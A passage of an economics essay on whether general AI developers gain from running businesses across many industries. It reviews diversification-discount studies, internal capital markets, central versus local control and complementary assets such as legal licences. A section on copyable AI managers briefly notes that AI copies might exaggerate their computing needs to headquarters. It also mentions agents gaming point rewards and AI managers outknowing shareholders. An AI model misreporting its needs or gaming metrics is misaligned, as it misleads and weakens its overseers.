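The third comparison is probably the most damaging to the original finding, because these firms had only one line of business and diversification couldn't have caused their discount. Diversified firms had a somewhat larger discount of 15.2 percent in the same test, but the difference came mostly from small firms. Among firms with sales above $250 million, the difference was not statistically significant.

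The 7 percent premium also disappeared once Hund and colleagues allowed for other differences between firms. They argue that diversification doesn't destroy value on average, not that it adds value. Their main comparison ignores industry, so it may match a firm that is half retailer and half technology company with a pure retailer. They tested for this and concluded that such mismatches explain some of the premium, but that correcting for them is unlikely to bring back the discount.

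The right comparison is still debatable. An investor who wants to break up a firm cares about what the pieces would be worth as small companies, and small companies have higher ratios. But a division of an old manufacturer wouldn't start growing like a young company just because it had new owners. On balance, Hund and colleagues' comparison, which suggests an average effect of roughly zero, seems closer to the truth. Their sample is also the largest and extends to the most recent year.

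### Related and unrelated businesses

An average of zero could hide gains from combining similar businesses and losses from combining very different ones. Berger and Ofek found some support for this. The discount was smaller when all of a firm's businesses shared the first two digits of their industry codes, which identify broad groups such as chemicals. Villalonga's premium was also larger for firms that spread across neighbouring industries than for firms that spread across distant ones. Each unit on her diversification index raised q by 1.12 for neighbouring industries and by 0.41 for distant ones.

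But other results don't fit this pattern. Graham and colleagues found an apparent discount in firms that added a business line by acquisition, whether or not the acquisition was related. Hund and colleagues found that the discount, measured the traditional way, was slightly smaller when they counted only firms whose businesses were in different broad groups. When they matched firms by size, age and broad industry, firms in one group had a premium of 4 percent and firms in several groups had a premium of 10 percent, though the second figure is probably too high because it includes more mismatched industries.

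The evidence on vertical links is no clearer. Villalonga cites a study by Fan and Lang in which the discount was larger when a firm's segments supplied each other. That would suggest a larger discount for a developer that moves from renting out a model to selling products built on it. However, companies usually report closely linked activities as one segment, so the study may have missed most of the successful cases.

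Industry codes are also a crude guide to what businesses have in common, because they group businesses mainly by what they sell and economies of scope depend on shared inputs. A legal product and a medical product would count as unrelated even if both relied mainly on the same model. Ding's measure of shared knowledge is more relevant here, and it did predict whether growth in one industry helped another.

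In *Conglomerate Firms, Internal Capital Markets, and the Theory of the Firm*, Hoberg and Phillips matched each firm with others that sold similar things, based on the companies' own product descriptions instead of industry codes. With this matching, the average discount disappeared. Having products that competitors couldn't easily replicate predicted a high value for both diversified and single-industry firms. By that standard, a developer would gain little from entering an industry where other companies can offer much the same product by renting a model.

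### When and where diversification pays

Diversified firms can move money between their businesses, which should help most when outside investors are unwilling to lend. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was a good test of this. Hund and colleagues cite Kuppuswamy and Villalonga's finding that diversification became more valuable during the crisis, and confirm it with both the traditional measure and their own. Both measures fell again afterwards.

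Over a longer period, the traditional measure was highest during the technology boom of 1998 to 2000, when money was easy to raise. Hund and colleagues' measure was lowest in the boom and highest at the worst point of the recession. This matches what the theory predicts, which is another reason to prefer their measure. By the same reasoning, diversification should be more valuable in countries where banks and stock markets work badly.

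Boguth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared divisions with independent firms in the same industry. Across industries, the average result ranged from a discount of 56 percent to a premium of 19 percent. Divisions in weak industries did 19 percent better by this comparison than divisions in strong ones. Divisions had a premium of 11 percent in industries that need a lot of capital and a discount of 29 percent in industries that need little. An independent steel company may struggle to pay for a new plant in a bad year, but a division can draw on the rest of the firm's profits.

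These results aren't very encouraging for AI developers. The lowest relative values were in energy, high technology and healthcare, and two of those are obvious markets for AI. Divisions also did worse in industries with a lot of research spending or patents. They did 32 percent worse in competitive industries than in concentrated ones, and their relative value fell when governments deregulated their industry.

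One explanation that Boguth and colleagues cite is that a diversified firm can't credibly commit to one market. A rival may stay out of an industry if it expects the leading company there to invest heavily. If that company's headquarters can move the money elsewhere, the rival has less reason to stay out. An AI developer could have this problem with computing power. A legal software company might reasonably expect a developer to take chips away from the developer's own legal product whenever it needed them to train a new model.

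The financial advantage of diversification may also be small for the leading developers, because they seem to lack computing power more than money. But in a chip shortage, computing power could help them much as capital helps diversified firms in a crisis. If a developer had secured chips in advance, its new businesses could grow while independent companies without chips couldn't, but only until the shortage ended.

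### What this implies for AI developers

All of these studies measure market value, usually per dollar of sales or assets, rather than costs, so a firm can have economies of scope and a discount at the same time. Suppose a developer has sales of 100 and is worth 300, which is normal for a company like it. It borrows 50 to build a legal software business that has sales of 100 and is worth 60. Specialists with the same sales are worth 80. The developer's shareholders gain 10, perhaps because it already had the model. But its actual value is 360 and its imputed value is 380, so its excess value is −0.05.

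Maksimovic and Phillips make the same point about the whole literature. Business schools teach managers to maximise the total value their investments add, not the ratio of value to cost, but the discount is a comparison of ratios. A firm that takes on every worthwhile project will often have a lower ratio than one that takes on only the best. Nor does a premium prove that diversification saves costs, since a firm might have one because it pays less tax or faces less competition.

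The samples also leave out many of the businesses an AI developer might enter. Most exclude companies with a financial business, so they contain almost no evidence about entering banking or insurance. In Hund and colleagues' sample, 60 percent of diversified firms had all their businesses in one broad industry group. Few firms have combined fields as different as law, banking and drug discovery, so we can infer little from the average about how such a combination would perform.

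The more fundamental difference is that diversified firms mostly shared money and managers, which are rival inputs, and none had a worker it could copy. If sharing managers saved little, the average firm would have had little to gain from diversifying, and a result near zero would be unsurprising. Such a result wouldn't rule out larger gains from sharing an AI model.

The closest precedents for general AI developers are firms with a lot of knowledge they could use in more than one business. *Why Firms Diversify* (Morck and Yeung, 2003) connects the success of diversification to information-based assets, such as those created by research. Large or diversified firms with few of these assets were unusually likely to be targets of hostile takeovers, which suggests that investors thought someone else could run them better. Small, undiversified firms that had such assets were unusually likely to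 be targets of friendly mergers. The paper also cites Livermore's 1935 study of US mergers around 1900, which linked intangible assets such as research and advertising to better performance after a takeover.

This evidence somewhat favours AI developers, because a general model is an information-based asset that applies to far more industries than most research does. But the evidence concerns assets that rivals couldn't rent. A drug company can keep competitors from using its patent, while a developer that sells API access gives its competitors in each industry much of the advantage it has. Divisions in research-heavy industries also tended to have low relative values, so owning a lot of knowledge doesn't ensure success in industries where competitors also have a lot.

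Even so, the record of diversified firms is a reasonable starting point. Like AI developers, many of them had something that looked cheap to reuse, such as a brand, a patent or a computer system, and their managers presumably expected it to give them an advantage in new industries. On average, investors valued them about the same as specialists. Without evidence about a developer's costs in a particular industry, it would be sensible to expect its business there to be worth about as much as a specialist's. The estimate should be higher where the model makes up a large share of the cost and specialists can't rent one as good.

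Any such expectation should be loose, because diversified firms vary so much in value. Boguth and colleagues cite standard deviations of excess value between 0.36 and 0.63, several times the average discount. If excess values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, then even with an average discount of 12 percent, about four in ten diversified firms would have a premium. Some of that variation is measurement error, but a single developer could plausibly do much better or much worse than the average.

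## Why running many businesses is costly and which costs AI removes

If investors value diversified firms about as highly as specialists, either diversified firms save little by sharing inputs or running several businesses adds costs that offset the savings. Economists have mostly looked for those costs at headquarters. Executives there know less about each business than the people who run it, they have to divide their attention, and the managers below them compete for funding. A company staffed by copies of one AI model might avoid some of these problems.

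### Picking winners

Economists call the way headquarters divides money, staff or computing power among a firm's businesses an internal capital market. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) explains how this can create value. Headquarters can take money from one business and give it to another, which Stein calls "winner-picking". A bank can refuse a loan, but it can't move money from one borrower to another in this way.

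In Stein's model, managers enjoy running their projects, so they exaggerate how well the projects will do. Investors know this and supply less money than managers ask for, so even good projects get too little. Suppose investors will put only $50 million into each of two projects, one of which returns 30 percent and the other 5 percent. As separate firms, the projects earn $17.5 million between them. If one company owned both, its headquarters could put the same $100 million into the better project and earn $30 million.

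A headquarters with more projects has more to choose from but monitors each less closely. The effect of spreading projects across industries is harder to predict. Industries have good years at different times, so a broad firm gains more from moving money between them. But headquarters has to rank its projects correctly, which is easier when they are alike. If it overestimates the return on every legal project by a fifth, it still ranks a legal project that returns 12 percent above one that returns 10. But it wrongly ranks the 12 percent project above a drug project that returns 13, because it expects 14.4 percent from the legal one. Stein concludes that internal capital markets may sometimes work better with a small, focused set of projects.

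Maksimovic and Phillips describe some evidence of winner-picking within a single field, from Guedj and Scharfstein's study of 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Small firms, which typically had only one drug, were more likely than mature firms to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second, and their drugs did much worse in the second phase. The pattern was strongest among young firms with plenty of cash. A manager with one drug has little reason to give up on it, whereas a company with several can put the money into another.

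Even good winner-picking can weaken managers' incentives to earn money. *The Benefit and Cost of Winner-Picking* (Gautier and Heider, 2008) points out that managers of winning divisions can rely on money that other divisions earn, while managers who expect to lose their earnings have less reason to produce them.

### Lobbying and the subsidy of weak businesses

Headquarters may also move money in the wrong direction, from strong divisions to weak ones. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, try to explain why this often seems to happen. In their model, division managers can spend time making themselves attractive to other employers, which helps them bargain for more from the chief executive. Managers of weak divisions do more of this because they have less to lose by neglecting their work.

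Suppose a strong division produces $1 billion a year, a weak one produces $200 million, and each division's manager enjoys perks worth 1 percent of its output. A manager who spends a tenth of the year on self-promotion loses a tenth of the division's output. That costs the strong division's manager $1 million in perks and the weak division's manager $200,000. If self-promotion earns a manager $500,000, only the weak division's manager will do it.

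The chief executive could pay the weak division's manager the $500,000 in cash, or provide it as perks by moving investment from the strong division to the weak one. Suppose the move would raise the weak division's output by $50 million and lower the strong one's by $60 million. The manager would get the same $500,000, but the firm would lose $10 million. A chief executive whose own perks are 1 percent of total output would lose only $100,000 of them, and would keep $500,000 of cash in a budget that also benefits the chief executive.

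This result requires two conflicts of interest. If division managers alone had their own aims, the firm would overpay some of them but still invest efficiently. If the chief executive alone did, the firm might grow too large, but the chief executive would still want to invest the firm's money where it earned most. Scharfstein and Stein expect the worst subsidies where divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive has weak financial incentives.

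Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, reach a similar prediction while assuming that headquarters does the best it can. Headquarters can decide how much each division invests, but it can't commit in advance to how the divisions will split the profits. A division can choose an efficient project, whose profits it will have to share, or a defensive one, whose profits are smaller but easier to keep.

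For example, suppose a strong division can earn 100 from an efficient project or 62 from a defensive one, and a weak division earns 20. If they split the total equally under the efficient project, the strong division gets 60, less than the 62 it can keep from the defensive one, so it chooses the defensive project and the firm earns 82. Headquarters might move some investment to the weak division, so that the strong one can earn only 90 or 56 and the weak one earns 26. The strong division now gets 58 from the efficient project, more than the 56 from the defensive one, so it chooses the efficient project. The firm earns 116, less than the ideal 120 but much more than 82. If the weak division had earned 90 from the start, headquarters would not have needed to subsidize it.

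Rajan and colleagues therefore predicted that money flows to the better opportunities in firms with similar divisions, but can flow to the worse ones in firms with very different divisions. They tested this on 13,947 yearly observations of US firms from 1980 to 1993. As divisions became more diverse, those with above-average opportunities invested too little, those with below-average opportunities invested too much, and the firms were worth less. A developer combining law, banking and drug discovery could have the same problem.

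### Are the subsidies real?

Researchers usually can't see money move between divisions, so Rajan and colleagues inferred it by comparing each division's investment with that of single-industry firms. They also used those firms' market values to estimate the division's opportunities. Both measures are imprecise. Maksimovic and Phillips report that Whited re-examined earlier studies in which divisions seemed to respond too little to their opportunities. After she corrected for errors in measuring those opportunities, divisions and single-industry firms responded about equally.

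Maksimovic and Phillips had put forward a more favourable account themselves in 2002. In their model, a firm enters the industries where it is productive, and its costs rise as it grows because good management is scarce. With two industries and slightly simplified notation, its profit is

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ − g(x₁² + x₂²) − h(x₁ + x₂)²

where x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the two businesses, and v₁ and v₂ are what each unit earns before the costs of growth. The g term is the cost of growing within one industry. The h term is the cost of stretching something the businesses share, such as senior managers' attention. The firm operates in both industries unless one earns more than (g + h)/h times as much per unit as the other.

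With g at 5 and h at 2, which Maksimovic and Phillips use in a simulation, the cut-off is 3.5. The table compares this with a firm for which sharing managers costs nothing:

| Earnings per unit, first and second business | Cost of sharing, h | Size of first business | Size of second business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 60 | 2 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 150 and 60 | 2 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 and 60 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
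| 150 and 60 | 0 | 15 | 6 |

When the first industry booms, a firm with scarce managers shrinks its second business by almost half, even though nothing has gone wrong there. Without the cost of sharing managers, h, the firm enters every industry where it can earn a profit, and a boom in one doesn't affect its business in the others. If AI managers eliminated h, this model would predict much broader firms.

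Maksimovic and Phillips tested the model on about 270,000 yearly observations of manufacturing divisions from 1977 to 1992, using factory records instead of company reports. Productive divisions grew faster, especially when demand in their industry was rising. A division grew more slowly if its owner's divisions in other industries were more productive, and more slowly still if those industries were booming. This pattern is roughly the opposite of subsidising weak divisions. Firms that later sold or closed at least a quarter of their divisions had managed resources less well, but even they didn't systematically favour unproductive divisions.

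A diversified firm can also sell a business it runs badly. Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala (2008), in *Post-Merger Restructuring and the Boundaries of the Firm*, found that acquirers sold 27 percent of the acquired companies' plants within three years and closed another 19 percent. The plants they kept became more productive.

However, managers' attention seems to be a constraint. Schoar (2002), in *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity*, found that diversified firms' plants were more productive than those of single-industry firms at any given time, but that firms became less productive when they diversified. Productivity rose at the plants they bought but fell at the plants they already owned, which Schoar calls the "new toy" effect. For example, if productivity rises by 3 percent at 20 new plants and falls by 2 percent at 80 old ones, average productivity falls by 1 percent.

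Such a fall doesn't prove that diversifying was a mistake, since the alternatives may have been worse. The fall may not be typical either. In *The Productivity Effects Of Corporate Diversification*, Bet (2024) estimates that diversification raised productivity on average among US manufacturers, although the effect varied widely between industries.

The evidence that management is scarce seems stronger than the evidence that companies systematically subsidize weak divisions. AI could ease that scarcity if it can do managers' work, but headquarters would still need to know enough about each business to manage it.

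### Local knowledge and central control

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI changes this. They build on the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, in which ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything.

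Their model has two local managers and a headquarters. In a café chain, for example, each manager runs one café. The three first agree who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the profits.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the two managers and headquarters each get their Shapley value, which is the average of what a party adds to the group over every order in which the three could join. The managers can't work together without headquarters. Of the six orders, a manager joins last in two and joins headquarters alone in one. In the other three, the manager joins before headquarters and so adds only what they can produce alone. A manager's incentive to make an effort is therefore one-third of the effort's value to the whole group, plus one-sixth of its value when the manager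 works only with headquarters, plus half of its value when the manager works alone.

Two numbers decide who should own the cafés. The coordination gain, λ, measures how many times more valuable a manager's effort is when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the effort's value that remains if the manager works without headquarters. Let V be the value of a little more effort when a manager works with headquarters and one café. The first part of the incentive is the same whoever owns the cafés, and the rest is

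- λV/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, because a manager without headquarters then has no café to run
- V/6 + αV/2 if each manager owns one.

Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. If V is 60 and α is 0.2, local ownership gives 10 + 6 = 16 and central ownership gives 10λ, so λ has to be more than 1.6, which means coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 60 percent more valuable. Central ownership can also be better at a lower λ, because headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés.

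The result reverses if a café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has. When one manager bargains with headquarters, only that manager's café is then usable, even if headquarters owns both, so that deal produces no coordination gain. Central ownership gives 10 and local ownership still gives 16. Headquarters' incentive is the same in both cases, so the managers should own the cafés however large λ is.

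AI can weaken this argument by turning local knowledge into something a firm can store and copy. It can read old records, learn from transcripts of skilled people at work, and find patterns that no person would notice. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, whose sales data may reveal more about customers' tastes than a local shopkeeper knows. Once headquarters can own both the café and its local knowledge, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

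Headquarters must also be able to process what it knows. If it can handle only K of N businesses, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With ten businesses and α at 0.2, λ has to be above 6.2 if headquarters can handle two of them, 2.5 if it can handle five, and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI models that can read more documents at once, work faster and search large databases would raise K, the number of businesses headquarters can handle.

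### Larger firms or broader ones?

The model covers central control in general, and it assumes that λ is the same whether headquarters combines a chain of cafés or a group of unrelated businesses. The assumption seems reasonable for cafés, which can share menus and suppliers. But a lawyer's work probably doesn't become much more valuable when the same company also runs a drug laboratory. If λ is 1.05, the condition for two businesses holds only when α is below about 0.017, which would mean that a manager could achieve almost nothing without headquarters.

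AI removes obstacles to central control, but it doesn't necessarily raise λ. The best reason to expect a higher λ in unrelated industries is probably that AI copies can pool their experience. Renting a model may also favor independence. An independent law firm that can rent a good model from any of several developers can do well without a particular headquarters, so its α is high. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI could also pass headquarters' knowledge to local managers, although they expect central control to prevail where businesses depend heavily on each other.

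Their historical evidence is also mostly about firm size. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to bake, which cookies to emphasise and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Across industries, firms that invested heavily in information technology grew, more in sales than in staff.

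These companies mostly did more of what they already did. Over the same period, according to Maksimovic and Phillips, diversified firms' smaller businesses fell from 27.5 percent of US manufacturing output at the start of the 1980s to 23.5 percent by the end of the 1990s, while these firms' main divisions held steady at about half. Many other things changed in those years, including attitudes to conglomerates, so this is weak evidence that computers made firms narrower. But it does suggest that cheaper information doesn't automatically make them broader.

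Earlier information technology may be a poor guide to AI, since it helped managers make decisions but couldn't replace the managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions. They mention one direct trial, Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small online shop. The model failed to make a profit and made some absurd choices. But it is several generations old by late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

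Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe several forces that could keep decisions local:

- AI may handle common cases well but lack data on rare ones, such as unusual diagnoses or very individual tastes.
- Some decisions can't wait for a distant computer. A signal to Mars and back takes at least four minutes, and traders put their computers close to the exchange to save milliseconds.
- AI agents can't foresee everything either, so the ones on the spot may need authority to deal with surprises.
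- Laws may require a licensed professional, keep data in one country or block mergers, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist.

They expect these exceptions to cover less of the economy as AI improves, but they don't expect a steady decline. Local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, and AI itself is likely to cause some turbulence. For developers, the legal limits could matter most, because law, medicine and banking all have them.

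### Managers that can be copied

The managers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe need a personal reason to make an effort, but AI managers might not. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies could set strategy for every product, check all the code and handle every negotiation. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing power for the central copy that directs them. He expects no conflict of interest between the company and its AI staff, and little misunderstanding among the staff.

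If that is right, several costs of diversification should fall. An AI manager wouldn't lose motivation when headquarters gave its division's earnings to another division, the problem Gautier and Heider describe. It would also have little bargaining power. Scharfstein and Stein's managers can demand more because they have other job offers and replacing them would reduce the firm's output. A firm that can start another copy of an AI manager within minutes has no reason to offer it more to stay, even if the copy has aims of its own.

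It is harder to guarantee that copies of an AI share aims than that they share skills. Two copies with identical weights can behave differently if they have different instructions. If headquarters judges one copy by the legal business's profits and another by the bank's, both have a reason to exaggerate how many chips they need. Headquarters could judge every copy by the whole firm's profits, but then it would be hard to tell which copies had made good decisions.

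Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* discusses a small-scale example of this problem. DeepMind trained AI agents to win team games of capture the flag. A win or a loss carries too little information to teach an agent much, so the agents learned mainly from points they earned during each game, and an agent could collect points while neglecting its team. DeepMind addressed this by training a population of 30 agents and replacing those that did badly with altered versions of those that did well. Gwern also notes that learning to cooperate with copies of oneself is difficult, because each round of training changes all the copies at once and can disrupt any signals they had developed.

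Copies that agree with each other may still disagree with the firm's owners. Patel concedes that the conflict between managers and shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything and the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. By Scharfstein and Stein's reasoning, this conflict wouldn't bring back the subsidies to weak divisions, because those also require division managers who can bargain. But the firm could still grow too large or fund projects that don't serve its owners.

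Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten managers has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a new regulation. The chance that all ten get it wrong is one in ten billion if they are people who judge independently, but it could be close to 10 percent if they are copies working from the same information. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a firm managed by copies is much more likely to make the mistake in every industry at once.

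### One giant firm

Patel asks whether the first firm to automate everything would take over the whole economy, since it would not need to pay other companies' markups. In Coase's terms, organising work inside the firm would cost very little, because copies of the same model could pass information directly to each other.

But AI agents could also make markets cheaper to use by comparing suppliers, negotiating contracts and checking the results. Firms would grow only where their internal costs fell faster than the cost of using markets. That might happen where the work requires a lot of confidential information, which a company will share more readily with its own AI agents than with another company's.

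Gwern accepts that planning can work on a large scale, because companies like Walmart and Uber already solve enormous planning problems without internal markets. His objection is instead that a plan needs some measure of success, such as the number of daily users, and a firm can do well by its own measure while becoming less useful. Profit and loss eventually expose this, but very slowly, because a bankruptcy is a single piece of information about billions of decisions, and a large company like Sears can take decades to fail. So Gwern sees planning and the market as complementary, with firms making most decisions through internal planning and the market removing those whose planning has gone wrong.

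A firm that owned the whole economy would lose this check. Suppose one of its units processes 100 million insurance claims at a cost of $1 each. The unit makes a profit of $10 million if headquarters sets the internal price at $1.10, and a loss of $10 million if it sets the price at $0.90. Headquarters could normally compare its price with what other companies charge. If it owned all of them, it would have no outside price to compare, so it could not tell from the unit's profit or loss whether the unit was any good.

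Gwern's argument against a single giant firm is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a developer running businesses in ten industries. As long as the developer has competitors in each, it can compare prices and lose customers when it does badly. Gwern thinks good companies haven't taken over because they are hard to copy, so easier copying might even help such firms spread. But evolution also needs variation, and there would be little if all of a firm's businesses were exact copies, so competition between different firms would still be useful.

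### Dividing up the computing power

Developers in 2026 have human managers, so lobbying and divided attention still matter. They must also decide which uses get scarce computing power. In the earlier example, a developer made $0.80 of profit on each dollar of computing power used by its API customers, but about $0.17 on each dollar used for claims processing. A headquarters good at winner-picking would give the computing power to the API customers. One that behaved as Scharfstein and Stein predict might protect the claims business's share because its manager was threatening to leave.

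Anthropic's rationing during the shortage seems closer to winner-picking, because the company reportedly trained models at quieter times so that the same chips could serve both customers and research. But it was choosing between those two uses, not between industries. To judge whether a developer was subsidising a weak product, we would need to know how much each product earned from its computing power, and the published accounts don't break spending down that far.

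A shortage of chips also limits how far AI can reduce the cost of sharing. In Maksimovic and Phillips's model, h could represent computing power as well as managers' attention. If AI managers halved h from 2 to 1, the second business would grow from 2.4 to 3.7 at the original earnings of 100 and 60, still well short of the 6 it would reach if sharing cost nothing. The developer would stay out of the second industry only if the first earned more than six times as much per unit, instead of 3.5 times. So better management alone could make developers noticeably more diversified, but their businesses would still have to compete with each other for scarce chips.

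## What an entrant needs besides the model

A developer with AI managers and plenty of chips would still need a licence and capital to open a bank. In the ten-industry example, complementary assets like these (k) made up $1 billion of the $1.1 billion cost of entering each industry. They also affect who gets the profit, because a company that controls something scarce can charge a lot for it.

### Who profits when a technology is easy to get

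In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) tried to explain why innovators often earn little from their work while customers and imitators benefit. He concluded that when an innovation is easy to imitate, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets it needs.

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that article, separates generic assets from specialised ones. The equipment for making running shoes is mostly generic, so a shoe designer can easily hire a manufacturer. But Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, which were of little use without the engine.

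A company whose innovation is hard to copy can license it or take its time acquiring specialised assets. If the innovation is easy to copy, the company has to secure those assets before its imitators do. Otherwise the assets' owners can take most of the profit, or conceivably all of it if they have a monopoly.

The British company EMI launched the CAT scanner in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a sophisticated machine, and EMI was slow to realise this. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, brought out competing scanners. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

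Customers can often rent a similar model from another developer or download one. This has much the same effect on price as competitors taking apart EMI's scanner did, even though customers can't take a model apart. Suppose a medical AI product earns $100 million a year after all costs except the model and the patient records it needs. If three developers have equally good models and only one hospital group has suitable records, the developers will undercut each other and the hospital group will keep nearly all the money. A developer will keep nearly all of it if no one else has a good enough model and three hospital groups have suitable records.

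### Which assets protect AI developers

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's theory to AI and predict that a few large firms will control general models. They expect patents to matter little and secrets to leak eventually, so they expect lasting protection to come from six complementary assets: computing infrastructure, the ability to serve models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and improvements from user feedback.

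Their evidence includes the leak of Meta's Llama model in 2023. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the new language models from startups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants, but customers still widely adopted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues also point to synthetic insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents expired because of assets like brands and distribution.

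But the six assets mostly protect developers from other developers. Azoulay and colleagues analyse only competition between makers of general models, and they think competition is most likely among the applications built on top. A large data centre helps OpenAI compete with a new AI company, but OpenAI would still need a licence to open a bank. In insulin, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk own the relevant assets, which would be an obstacle to an AI developer as they would to any other entrant.

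Some of the six might still help a developer enter other industries. For example, a hospital may prefer a supplier with a record of careful safety testing. But an application company that rents the same model also gets part of that benefit.

### What a developer can copy, buy, rent or automate

The assets that an industry demands differ a lot in how a newcomer can get them:

| Asset | Copy | Buy or build | Rent | Automate |
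|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Only where the law allows | Sometimes | Often | Partly, with simulated data |
| Licences | No | Apply, or buy a licensed firm where permitted | Sometimes, through a partner | Only the paperwork |
| Ability to bear liability | No | Hold capital or buy insurance | A partner can accept the risk | Only by making fewer mistakes |
| Distribution | No | Yes, but slowly | Yes, through resellers | Partly |
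| Integration with customers' systems | Partly, between similar customers | Yes | Yes, through consultants | Mostly, once the customer grants access |
| Trust | Only as far as the developer's own name carries | By buying a respected firm | Through a partner's name | No |
| Physical plant | No | Yes | Often | Partly, with robots |

Integration is the most similar to the model, since it is largely software. Liability differs because its cost grows with use. A medical tool that answers 10 million questions a year and causes a $1 million loss once in every 100,000 answers would cost its owner $100 million a year, even if the answers cost almost nothing to produce. Insurance makes that cost more predictable but doesn't remove it.

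Teece warns that renting a scarce asset is also risky, because the partner who supplies it may learn the technology and become a competitor. This is harder if the partner can only use the technology through an API.

### Legal services

A developer can sell software to law firms, but ownership rules would usually stop it from practising law itself. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4* (2015) is typical of the rules in US states. It prohibits lawyers from sharing fees with nonlawyers, with a few exceptions, and from practising in a for-profit company if a nonlawyer owns any part of it or sits on its board. In such a state, k is effectively infinite, because a developer can't buy a law firm at any price.

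Arizona is the main exception. It abolished its version of the rule and now licenses "alternative business structures" (ABSs), law firms that nonlawyers can own. The Arizona ABS Committee's *ABS Committee Annual Report to Supreme Court for 2024* (2025) counts 114 active licences, 51 of them granted that year. By April 2026 the state had approved more than 150 applications, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the accounting firm KPMG had started a law firm there that uses AI.

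An Arizona licence is of limited use elsewhere, and other states have been making it less useful. California, Florida, Maryland and Texas restrict their lawyers from working with ABSs in other states. A new Illinois law bans sharing fees with them (Law360, *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry*). It also tries to limit law firms' use of managed services organisations, which run the business side of a firm for a fee and could otherwise give a developer another route into the market. Tennessee won't allow non-lawyer investors to own law firms either (O'Brien, 2026, *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms*). Arizona itself now requires ABSs to provide legal services themselves and to do some of their work for Arizonans (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business*). Washington State, however, is loosening its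 rules through a pilot programme.

England is much more open to AI law firms. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. The firm began by recovering debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court (Legal Futures, *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*). But named solicitors are still accountable for its work, so even this firm needs people the regulator can punish (Scottish Legal News, *England*).

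Legal data is also partly open. US court opinions are free to use, but the Westlaw database adds headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. A startup called ROSS built a search engine for about ten million opinions and trained it on about 25,000 memos, whose writers had used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame their questions. The Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use wasn't fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

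Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Third Circuit's decision for Thomson Reuters the first US appeals court ruling on whether training AI on copyrighted material can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The ruling concerned a direct competitor whose AI only retrieved passages, so courts may treat general models differently.

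A developer could instead have its model write new headnotes from the opinions. If the average opinion has 10,000 tokens, reading ten million opinions at $5 per million tokens would cost $500,000. If it cost $20 to have a lawyer check each opinion's headnotes, checking them all would cost $200 million. Cheap AI could therefore replace much of the writing and still leave the database's owner with an advantage, because lawyers already trust its headnotes.

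Trust matters even more at the top of the profession. *The scrambled competitive map*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, says no alternative provider could match the weight of an opinion letter from Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm. It cites reports that Kirkland & Ellis, the highest-grossing law firm in the world, is spending about $500 million over several years on AI that it will own. A developer entering law would face firms that already have the clients and can pay to adapt AI themselves.

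### Medicine and drug development

Time is often the scarce resource in drug development. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US industry group, estimated in 2021 that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first phase to approval, and that only about 8 percent of those that entered the first phase were approved. That time includes review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally aims to finish within ten months of accepting an application and charges a fee of more than $4 million.

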